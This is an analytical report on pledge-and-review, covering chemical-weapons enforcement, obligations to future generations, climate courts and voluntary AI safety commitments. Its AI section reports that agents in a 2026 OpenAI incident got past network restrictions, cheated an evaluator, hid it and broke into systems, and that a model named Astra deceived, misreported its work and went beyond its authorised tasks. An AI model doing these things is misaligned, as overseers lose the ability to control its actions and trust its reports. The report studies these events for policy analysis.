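| Syria uses sarin, 2013 | Yes, after the deal between Washington and Moscow | Required it to give up its chemical weapons |
| Syria uses sarin again, 2017 | No | Nothing; Russia vetoed a renewal of the investigators' mandate |
| Iran reported for non-compliance, 2026 | No | Russia and China expected to block any new penalty |

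Agreement in the UN Security Council made a response possible but did not guarantee that it would work. North Korea, for example, kept its weapons despite sanctions. Disagreement has also damaged the checks, as when Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel monitoring those sanctions in 2024.

The 2015 Iran deal prevented a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended, which any permanent member could veto. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refuse to recognise them, so the procedure restored the sanctions in law without making every major power apply them. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over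 nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the IAEA board's latest referral "an exercise in futility".

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can take decisions by a two-thirds vote. In 2018 they voted, over Russia's objections, to give the OPCW the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several of the attacks, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights. Some governments also impose their own penalties. The European Union has sanctions on 31 people and six organisations over chemical weapons, and in October 2026 it extended the legal basis for them to 2031, according to Інше ТВ's *ЄС продовжив санкційний механізм щодо застосування хімічної зброї до 2031 року* (2026).

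None of this made Bashar al-Assad's government disclose what it had kept. Rebels overthrew it in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the OPCW back. The organisation estimated that inspectors might have to examine more than 100 sites, whereas Assad's government had declared only 27.

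## What makes governments pay now to protect later generations?

Later generations cannot take part in treaty negotiations and have little influence in domestic politics. Governments answer to living voters, not to children or future generations (Day 2024, *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof' Our Global Governance System*).

### How each generation gains by passing costs on

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, calls this problem the tyranny of the contemporary. Gardiner (2022), in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, imagines generations that never overlap. Each cares only about its own time and can affect later generations but not earlier ones. Each can also do something that benefits it modestly but severely harms every later generation.

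Suppose, to invent some numbers, that polluting gains a generation 2 units and costs each later generation 5.

| Generation | Gain from polluting | Cost of earlier pollution | Total | Total if nobody pollutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | −10 | −8 | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 | −15 | −13 | 0 |

Polluting raises each generation's payoff by 2, whatever earlier generations did. All but the first would prefer a world in which nobody polluted. But the first has no reason to hold back, and once it has polluted, the second generation can't undo its loss by holding back.

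Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, argues that leaving costs to later generations is a worse problem than the free riding between states that treaties usually try to prevent. Two countries that share a lake can punish or reward each other, but people can't punish or reward a generation that died before they were born, so neither penalties nor reciprocity will help.

Real generations overlap, and some of the victims are already alive. *We Never Had Paris* (Gardiner 2026) cites a study which found that children who were under ten in 2020 face about a fourfold increase in extreme weather events over their lives even if warming stops at 1.5°C, while people over 55 will notice little change. Other harms will come much later. At 1.5°C of warming, scientists tentatively expect the sea to rise two to three metres over 2,000 years.

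Economists who treat climate change as a free-riding problem usually assume that each government protects the interests of its present and future citizens. If governments care mainly about their present citizens, they could end free riding and still agree only to the emissions cuts that suit people now alive. Gardiner calls such deals "shadow solutions". He expects governments to favour measures that bring benefits within a few decades, such as medium-term adaptation plans and solar geoengineering, over deep emissions cuts. On this view, even full membership and perfect compliance would be poor evidence that a treaty protects later generations.

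Gardiner's argument is hard to test. He predicts that shadow solutions will become more ambitious as the damage gets closer, so in *Paris in a Stormy Climate* (2026) he doesn't accept the fall in projected warming since 2015 as evidence against him. But a treaty among governments that cared somewhat about the future could produce the same gradual progress. People are also less selfish than the generations in his model, since many leave money to their heirs.

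### What does discounting do?

Economists usually count a future harm as smaller than the same harm today. At an annual discount rate of r, they divide a harm t years away by (1 + r)^t. Over a century, the choice of rate can matter more than the size of the harm.

| Discount rate | $1 trillion of harm in 10 years | $1 trillion of harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $905 billion | $370 billion |
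| 3% | $744 billion | $52 billion |
| 5% | $614 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 7% | $508 billion | $1.2 billion |

A government that could prevent the distant harm for $50 billion today would do so at 3% but not at 5%.

One reason for discounting is that money can be invested. If investments earn 5% a year, $7.6 billion set aside now would grow to $1 trillion in a century. That helps the victims only if somebody sets the money aside and leaves it invested. Another reason is that people prefer to have benefits sooner. A person may reasonably trade their own later comfort for comfort now, but one generation making that trade at another's expense is much harder to justify.

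Experts disagree widely about the discount rate. Broome and Foley (2016) report in *A World Climate Bank* that the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 climate review used a social discount rate of 1.25%, while Nordhaus took the market interest rate on safe assets to be about 6%. A harm a century away counts for about 98 times as much at 1.25% as at 6%.

### Is prevention already worth it for people alive today?

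Discounting reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe much less if it could happen within ten years. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing such catastrophes even if future generations don't count at all. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates to put the combined risk at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American's chance of dying this way in the next decade would then be about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

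They propose a package that includes vaccine development, early detection of new germs, nuclear risk reduction and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and then calculate its value as US agencies do for road safety:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
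2. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing one death is $7 million, which makes the total $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounted at 7% for ten years, this is worth $646 billion today, of which $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive.

These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's main value of $11.8 million per death prevented and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

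The weak point in this argument is the size of the risk reduction, which is a judgement. On the cautious assumptions, the package must lower the risk by at least 0.06 percentage points to be worth its cost, and nobody can observe whether it has. The case for preventing pandemics is better supported. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost.

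A second objection is that the method gives little weight to harms that begin a century from now, and almost none to shelters meant to help survivors rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley accept this because they think voters would reject a policy that imposed extreme costs on them for tiny reductions in extinction risk. Governments could still fund shelters if enough citizens wanted to pay for them. Some critics reply that people can regard extinction as especially terrible without demanding unlimited sacrifice, and that moral arguments move voters more than cost-benefit tables do.

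If the calculation is even roughly right, Gardiner's conflict between generations can't explain why governments neglect measures that would benefit their own voters. Free riding is part of the explanation. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries. Day adds that people underestimate dangers they have never experienced. Smallpox eradication was hard to fund despite its enormous return, so passing a cost-benefit test is not enough to make governments pay.

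### Could later generations share the cost?

Broome and Foley think the present generation could control climate change without any sacrifice. Along with its emissions, it leaves later generations roads, cities and other useful capital. It could build a little less of this capital, build more clean energy instead and consume as much as before.

Suppose a country consumes 80 units and invests 20, all in roads and buildings. It then moves 5 units of that investment into wind farms. People alive now still consume 80. Their descendants inherit roads and buildings worth 10 less to them but avoid climate damage worth 15, so they are better off.

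In a market economy, governments could shift investment from conventional projects to clean energy by borrowing. Selling bonds raises interest rates, so the least profitable conventional projects are no longer worth building. Governments could then spend the money on clean energy and on compensating people who lose from higher fuel prices, including the owners of coal and oil reserves. The transfer from future generations occurs because the present generation leaves them less conventional capital. Broome and Foley explain that selling the bonds is not literally borrowing from the future, because future taxpayers will repay future bondholders.

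One proposal is a World Climate Bank that would issue bonds lasting about 300 years, whereas markets treat 50 years as long-term. The bank would receive carbon taxes or a share of national revenues. Countries would have to be members to belong to bodies such as the World Trade Organization, a condition meant to discourage them from leaving the bank.

In a response published with the 2022 edition of *A World Climate Bank*, Arrhenius objects that reforms don't need to benefit everyone. Countries introduced universal suffrage even though people who lost power by it opposed it. Existing governments could also buy out fossil fuel companies themselves, and more cheaply, because they can threaten the companies with new laws. It is also unclear what it means for future people to be no worse off, since climate policy affects who will be born and how many. If the population were much larger, the same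 total resources could leave it in misery.

Nobody has created the bank, so the idea has not been tested directly. The closest large test is the European Union's pandemic recovery fund, which borrowed jointly from 2021 and will repay by 2058. Governments had to devote at least 37% of their national recovery plans to climate measures. In 2024, the EU's auditors estimated that the reported figure of €275 billion in climate spending was overstated by at least €34.5 billion. Debt can shift costs to later generations, but a government can also spend the borrowed money on its present voters and leave later ones with less capital and a damaged climate.

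### Can protection pay for itself now?

The conflict between generations shrinks if protection is cheap or immediately useful. In *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, Fritsch (2026) describes the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf's argument that this has already happened with energy. Renewable power has become cheaper than fossil fuels, so people who cut emissions no longer have to pay for a benefit that only their descendants receive.

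Fritsch replies that investors care about profit, and a cheap source of power is not always profitable. Energy use is also growing, so new solar power can add to fossil fuel use instead of replacing it. He cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that fossil fuel subsidies came to $7 trillion in 2022. Most of that sum is the cost of pollution and other damage that users don't pay for, not money governments hand out, but it shows how far prices still favour fossil fuels.

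The rapid growth of solar power since 2015 suggests that cheap technology has done more than most treaty rules to make emissions cuts acceptable. The same approach suits pandemics, because better vaccines and protective equipment also help against ordinary outbreaks. It is less useful for measures that help only after a disaster, such as shelters.

### Can courts enforce long-term pledges?

Courts can make a government keep a promise after its priorities change. In 2015, a Dutch court ruled for the environmental group Urgenda and ordered the state to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had been on course for a cut of about 17%. The Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019 on human rights grounds. The government closed a coal plant in Amsterdam early, and emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level. The pandemic and a mild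 winter contributed to the drop, and emissions rose again the next year.

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on how the burden of cutting emissions should be divided over time. A 2019 law required a 55% cut by 2030 but specified little for the years afterwards. The court used an expert estimate that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The law would have left less than 1 billion tonnes of that for after 2030, so young people would later have had to accept drastic limits on their freedom. In March 2021, the court ordered parliament to set out the later cuts in more detail. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. But in 2024 it loosened the law's yearly limits on individual sectors such as transport.

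A ruling has less effect when politicians resist it. KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, won its case at the European Court of Human Rights in April 2024. The judges found that Switzerland had missed its earlier emissions target and had not properly set national emissions limits. Two months later, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

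All three cases depended on living people. The German court said that unborn people do not yet hold individual rights, although the state has a general duty to protect the conditions of life for future generations. Judges therefore protect later generations mainly where those generations' interests match those of a living claimant.

The International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025, at the request of the UN General Assembly. It found that each country's Paris pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition, become more demanding over time and be capable of contributing adequately to the temperature goal. This reading is stricter than the treaty's use of "will" suggests. The court also said that states have climate duties under general international law, which apply even to countries outside the Paris Agreement, and that a state in breach may owe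 compensation.

The opinion is not binding, and the pledges governments submitted in the following months were not noticeably stronger. The opinion may be most useful in national courts, where lawyers can cite it against a government that the court in The Hague cannot compel.

### What happened to offices for future generations?

Some countries have appointed an official to represent future generations, who cannot vote. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner could demand information from the government and ask for time to examine a bill, which could delay it. Members of parliament came to resent the interference and the expense. They did not replace the first commissioner when the term ended in 2006, and they formally abolished the office in 2010.

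Hungary's commissioner for future generations, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop and challenge official permits. Less than four years later, a new constitution abolished the separate office and made the commissioner a less independent deputy to the general human rights ombudsman.

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Under a 2015 law, public bodies must consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review their conduct and make recommendations, to which they must publish a reply, but can't block their decisions. Day counts Wales among the places where envoys for future generations have had "real success". The best-known example is a motorway near Newport that the commissioner opposed and the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The First Minister cited the environmental damage it would cause, but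 also said it cost too much.

The weakest of these offices has lasted longest. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since Hungary's government was rewriting the whole constitution at the time. But a current majority has a reason to remove an office that can obstruct it.

Governments at the UN adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. It is not legally binding, and they plan to review it at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. Gardiner considers issue-by-issue and national reforms too limited. *A Call for a Global Constitutional Convention Focused on Future Generations* (2014) proposes a worldwide convention to design permanent institutions that would represent people living centuries or even thousands of years from now. His proposal fits his diagnosis, but present governments would have to approve those institutions,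 and by his own account they gain from not having them.

### Why are distant targets easy to promise?

A leader who promises net-zero emissions by 2050 will almost certainly have left office by then. The leader wins approval now, while successors pay for most of the emissions cuts and take the blame if the promise fails. Gardiner sees net-zero pledges as very long-term voluntary commitments that let governments appear to act.

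The target date alone is also a poor measure of the damage done before it. Imagine two countries that each emit 100 units a year and promise to reach zero in 30 years. One cuts steadily and emits about 1,500 units in total. The other waits 20 years, then cuts steadily to zero over the last ten, and emits about 2,500. Both keep their promise, but the second does two-thirds more damage and makes its later citizens cut three times as fast.

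Some governments also count on their successors to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but the technology may not be available on a large enough scale, according to an article on the academic website E-International Relations.

Near-term milestones make delay visible. Reports after ten years would show the first country emitting 67 units a year and the second still emitting 100. A limit on total emissions works even better, because a country that delays uses up its allowance sooner. Reviewers can also ask which policies are already in force, and count promised carbon removal separately from actual cuts.

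The Paris Agreement's five-yearly pledges can serve as milestones, but the agreement only encourages countries to publish mid-century plans, and no rule requires the pledges and plans to be consistent.

The United Kingdom's Climate Change Act of 2008 limits total emissions over successive five-year periods, and governments set each limit about 12 years ahead. An independent committee reports on progress every year, and ministers must reply. The country met its first three limits, partly because the financial crisis and the pandemic reduced emissions. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court found that the government's plans for meeting later limits were unlawful, years before the periods those limits covered were due to end.

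Milestones can still encourage the wrong action. Replacing coal with gas is a quick way to meet a 2030 target, but the new gas plants may run for decades. A later parliament can also remove the milestones. In October 2025, Britain's Conservative Party, which had supported the Climate Change Act in 2008, promised to repeal it.

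## What have states and companies pledged on AI, and have they kept their word?

Advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe if, for example, somebody used it to make biological weapons or people lost control of it. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines an incident between May and July 2026 involving AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. During cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI, agents got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel explains that people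 have lost control of an AI system that acts on its own when they can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut it down. The panel doesn't estimate how likely this is, but it warns that stopping these agents doesn't prove that people could stop more capable ones.

Rhodes and Kemp mapped international agreements as of 2019 and found very little on advanced AI. Companies and governments have since made many promises, nearly all voluntary.

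### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities
- share information about risks
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
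- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated images and sound
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- support research on risks to society
- use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept these commitments. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

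The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. Labelling of AI-generated content had the highest, 92%, but half the companies made no image or audio models and got those points automatically.

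A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, but the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and publishing security details could help thieves. High scores don't necessarily show that the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. Downs and colleagues similarly argued that states often keep treaties because the treaties require little change.

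### What did companies agree in Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 came closer to pledge-and-review. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Sixteen companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit, and the number later rose to 20. Each promised to write its own safety framework and publish it before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework must set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. If a company can't keep the risks below its thresholds, it must not develop or deploy the model. Companies may change their approach later but promised to explain such changes publicly.

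Eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had still not published a framework by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One of the three, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still had none in mid-2026. Many governments also missed the deadline for new pledges under the Paris Agreement, but a committee then wrote to them. Under the Seoul commitments, nobody is responsible for contacting companies that miss the deadline.

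*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. A company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%.

These are strict standards for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies promised rather than what they did. Even so, some of the gaps make the promises almost impossible to check. The Seoul commitments include setting thresholds clear enough for people to assess whether a company has crossed them, but every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Some measured risk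 relative to competitors, so companies could all lower their standards together.

### Do the frameworks get stronger?

Under the Paris Agreement, each new pledge is supposed to be stronger than the last. AI frameworks have no similar rule. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. Of about 300 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so those cases make up a little under half of all the changes.

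Companies often failed to explain these changes as they had promised in Seoul. xAI published no account of what it had changed in its four revisions. Companies did publish one for the other eight, but for 64% of the changes in those revisions, readers could not tell from it which commitment had changed and in what direction. In about half of those cases, the company had at least mentioned the general subject. Companies were vaguer about changes that weakened a commitment (70% were unclear) than about those that strengthened one (52%). Google DeepMind, for example, had illustrated its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. The new version refers only to "historical rates", but the announcement described the thresholds as sharper.

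Zhu coded the commitments with the help of language models, and no second person coded them independently. The models' labels often differed on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% is less certain than the direction of the changes. The study also can't show that companies meant to hide anything, because the staff who write a summary may remember what they added better than what they cut.

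### What happened when a pledge became costly?

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it dropped the implied promise to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold, but the evidence was often unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also acted slowly, and no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research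 organisation RAND, which said that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic also cited free-riding, arguing that if it paused and its competitors didn't, less careful companies could take the lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, accept that this problem is real. They also report Anthropic's claim that the old policy gave it a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, since this would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Barrett's models predict similar trouble when states are unsure where a threshold lies.

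Anthropic kept its existing protections. It promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund think this openness is better than a promise the company would not keep, and they note that the old policy had an escape clause. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added reporting, and that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress. The company explained itself publicly, as the Seoul commitments require, but it abandoned the kind of promise that made those commitments demanding.

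Other companies have retreated too. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger levels. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades measure safety practices in general rather than compliance with any one pledge. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI.

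OpenAI, by contrast, cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because it did not meet the company's safety and alignment standards. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. A month earlier, OpenAI had paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

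Cancelling a major release is costly, so OpenAI's standards did affect its decisions. But OpenAI wrote those standards, ran the tests and judged the results. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want a model that misreports its work. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that served its customers well but endangered everybody else.

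### Who reviews reports to the G7?

In 2023, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It contains 11 actions, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to describe how they follow the code by answering a standard questionnaire, as explained in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Companies that develop, supply or use advanced AI can take part, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

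The first round produced 25 reports, which the OECD analysed together. It launched a revised questionnaire in June 2026 and invites organisations to update their answers every year. The next analysis will include reports submitted by 1 September 2026. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD does not endorse or certify the organisations it lists. Its analysis therefore resembles the Paris Agreement's global stocktake more than a review of individual parties.

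The questionnaire also covers mainly current practices. Unless a company says what it will do by a certain date, a second report can show what has changed but not whether the company kept its word.

### What have governments promised?

Governments held the first of a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. China and the United States both signed the summit's declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration six months later, but China did not sign it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that China signed the declaration at the next summit, in Paris, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

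These declarations contain few promises that anyone could check. Ministers in Seoul hoped to develop proposals for common risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration set none. At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had reportedly not given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

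The UN has set up a scientific panel to assess AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss it, but neither collects pledges. The General Assembly created the panel of 40 independent experts in August 2025. Governments received its preliminary report in July 2026, just before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. The panel can give governments a shared account of the risks, but it has no inspectors. According to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, the panel says existing safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose.

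On 21 September 2026, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission. They call for:

1. companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks
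2. governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region get access to expertise
3. UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning an agreed level of measured ability

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by the following day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The first two matter most because they have, by the UN panel's estimate, 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, as reported in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The signatories can regulate AI in their own markets, but they can't control most frontier development. They also set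 no deadline, so there is little to review them on.

### What did the United States and China agree?

After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's one-page statement as light on details.

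The two governments still had to decide what the channel was for. An analyst told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. The International Health Regulations are more precise, setting a 24-hour deadline for reporting a possible international emergency.

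The US-China AI talks were due to take place around the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, and experts who spoke to VOA beforehand had modest hopes for them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no major breakthrough, but thought even a small agreement could be a basis for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, suggested the September summit might already have achieved about as much as relations between the two countries allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both reluctant to cooperate.

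Such talks may still reduce the risk of misunderstandings, and a working incident channel would be useful even without limits on AI.

### Which of these have a full review cycle?

A pledge-and-review system needs a deadline for pledges, a common format for comparing them, a reviewer other than the party that made the pledge, and another round of pledges to follow. The table compares the AI arrangements with the Paris Agreement.

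| Arrangement | Deadline | Common format | Outside reviewer | Next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Every five years | Partly | Experts and other governments | Pledges due in 2030 |
| White House commitments | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul commitments | Once, in February 2025 | No | Not required | No new framework due |
| G7 reporting | Only for inclusion in the OECD's analysis | Yes | OECD analyses reports together | Yearly updates invited |
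| Summit declarations | No | No | No | No renewal of pledges |
| Call for Control | No | No | No, though it asks for independent testing of models | Open to more signatures |
| US–China incident channel | None published | None published | No | No published schedule |

None of the AI arrangements has all four parts. The G7 system has the most regular reporting but doesn't involve setting targets, while the Seoul commitments produced real pledges but have no regular review. University researchers and campaign groups have done much of the reviewing. They can embarrass a company, but they can't make it hand over evidence or publish a new pledge.

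Some governments have begun turning the voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must assess their frameworks at least once a year and send any update to the EU's AI Office within five working days, explaining how and why the framework changed. California requires large developers to publish a framework and justify any important change within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear.

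These laws give regulators a date and a document to check, which the Seoul commitments lacked after February 2025. They have not yet made revisions to companies' frameworks noticeably easier to follow. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% afterwards, though this compares only three earlier revisions with five later ones. A company can still comply by writing a weaker framework and explaining why.

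## Could pledge-and-review reduce catastrophic risks from advanced technology?

Most of the evidence on pledge-and-review comes from climate change, which is a different problem from frontier AI or pathogens engineered to be more dangerous.

| | Climate change | Frontier AI | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many actors matter? | A few dozen large emitters | Perhaps a dozen companies, mostly in the United States and China | Thousands of laboratories and a growing number of skilled individuals |
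| How fast does the danger change? | Over decades | Over months | Over years |
| How visible is conduct? | Mostly visible in fuel statistics and satellite data | Data centres are visible, but training and testing are not | Hardly visible, because dangerous work looks like ordinary research |
| Can one defector cause the catastrophe? | No | Possibly | Yes |
| What does a state lose if it holds back and a rival doesn't? | Some industry and cheap energy | Possibly its commercial and military lead | Usually very little |

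The small number of AI developers should make an agreement easier. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so each can credibly threaten to stop cooperating if the other does, as with the Great Lakes. But Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that both may be less willing to limit AI development than emissions, because a country that slows down alone may fall behind a military rival.

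Partial participation is worth less when one defector can cause the catastrophe. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 1% chance per year of accidentally releasing a deadly virus, which makes the total risk about 9.6%. If nine of them cut their own risk by 90% and the other does nothing, the total falls to 1.9%. That is a large improvement, although more than half of the remaining risk comes from the laboratory that did nothing. But the efforts of the other nine achieve little against somebody who wants to release a virus on purpose, because that person can go to the laboratory with the weakest rules.

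### How often would states need to review AI pledges?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

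| Time between reviews | Existing process with this interval | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | – | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | – | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | Reports on biological weapons | 10 times |
| 3 years | Nuclear safety reviews | 1,000 times |
| 5 years | Paris pledges | 100,000 times |

If the length of tasks that models can do kept growing tenfold a year, models that could do one-hour tasks at the start of a five-year cycle could do tasks of about 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work, by the end. Nobody knows whether the trend can last that long. Being able to do tasks ten times as long doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous, but tests and safeguards designed for one year's models may be of little use for the next year's.

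The growth rate seems fairly reliable for this kind of task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, which implies that horizons grow by a factor of 8 to 13 in a year. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this pace that error would shift the date when models reach a given level by only about four months.

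Progress on ordinary work may be slower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with checkable answers, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which implies that task length at a given success rate at least roughly doubled in seven months. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow about threefold in one year and 380-fold in five.

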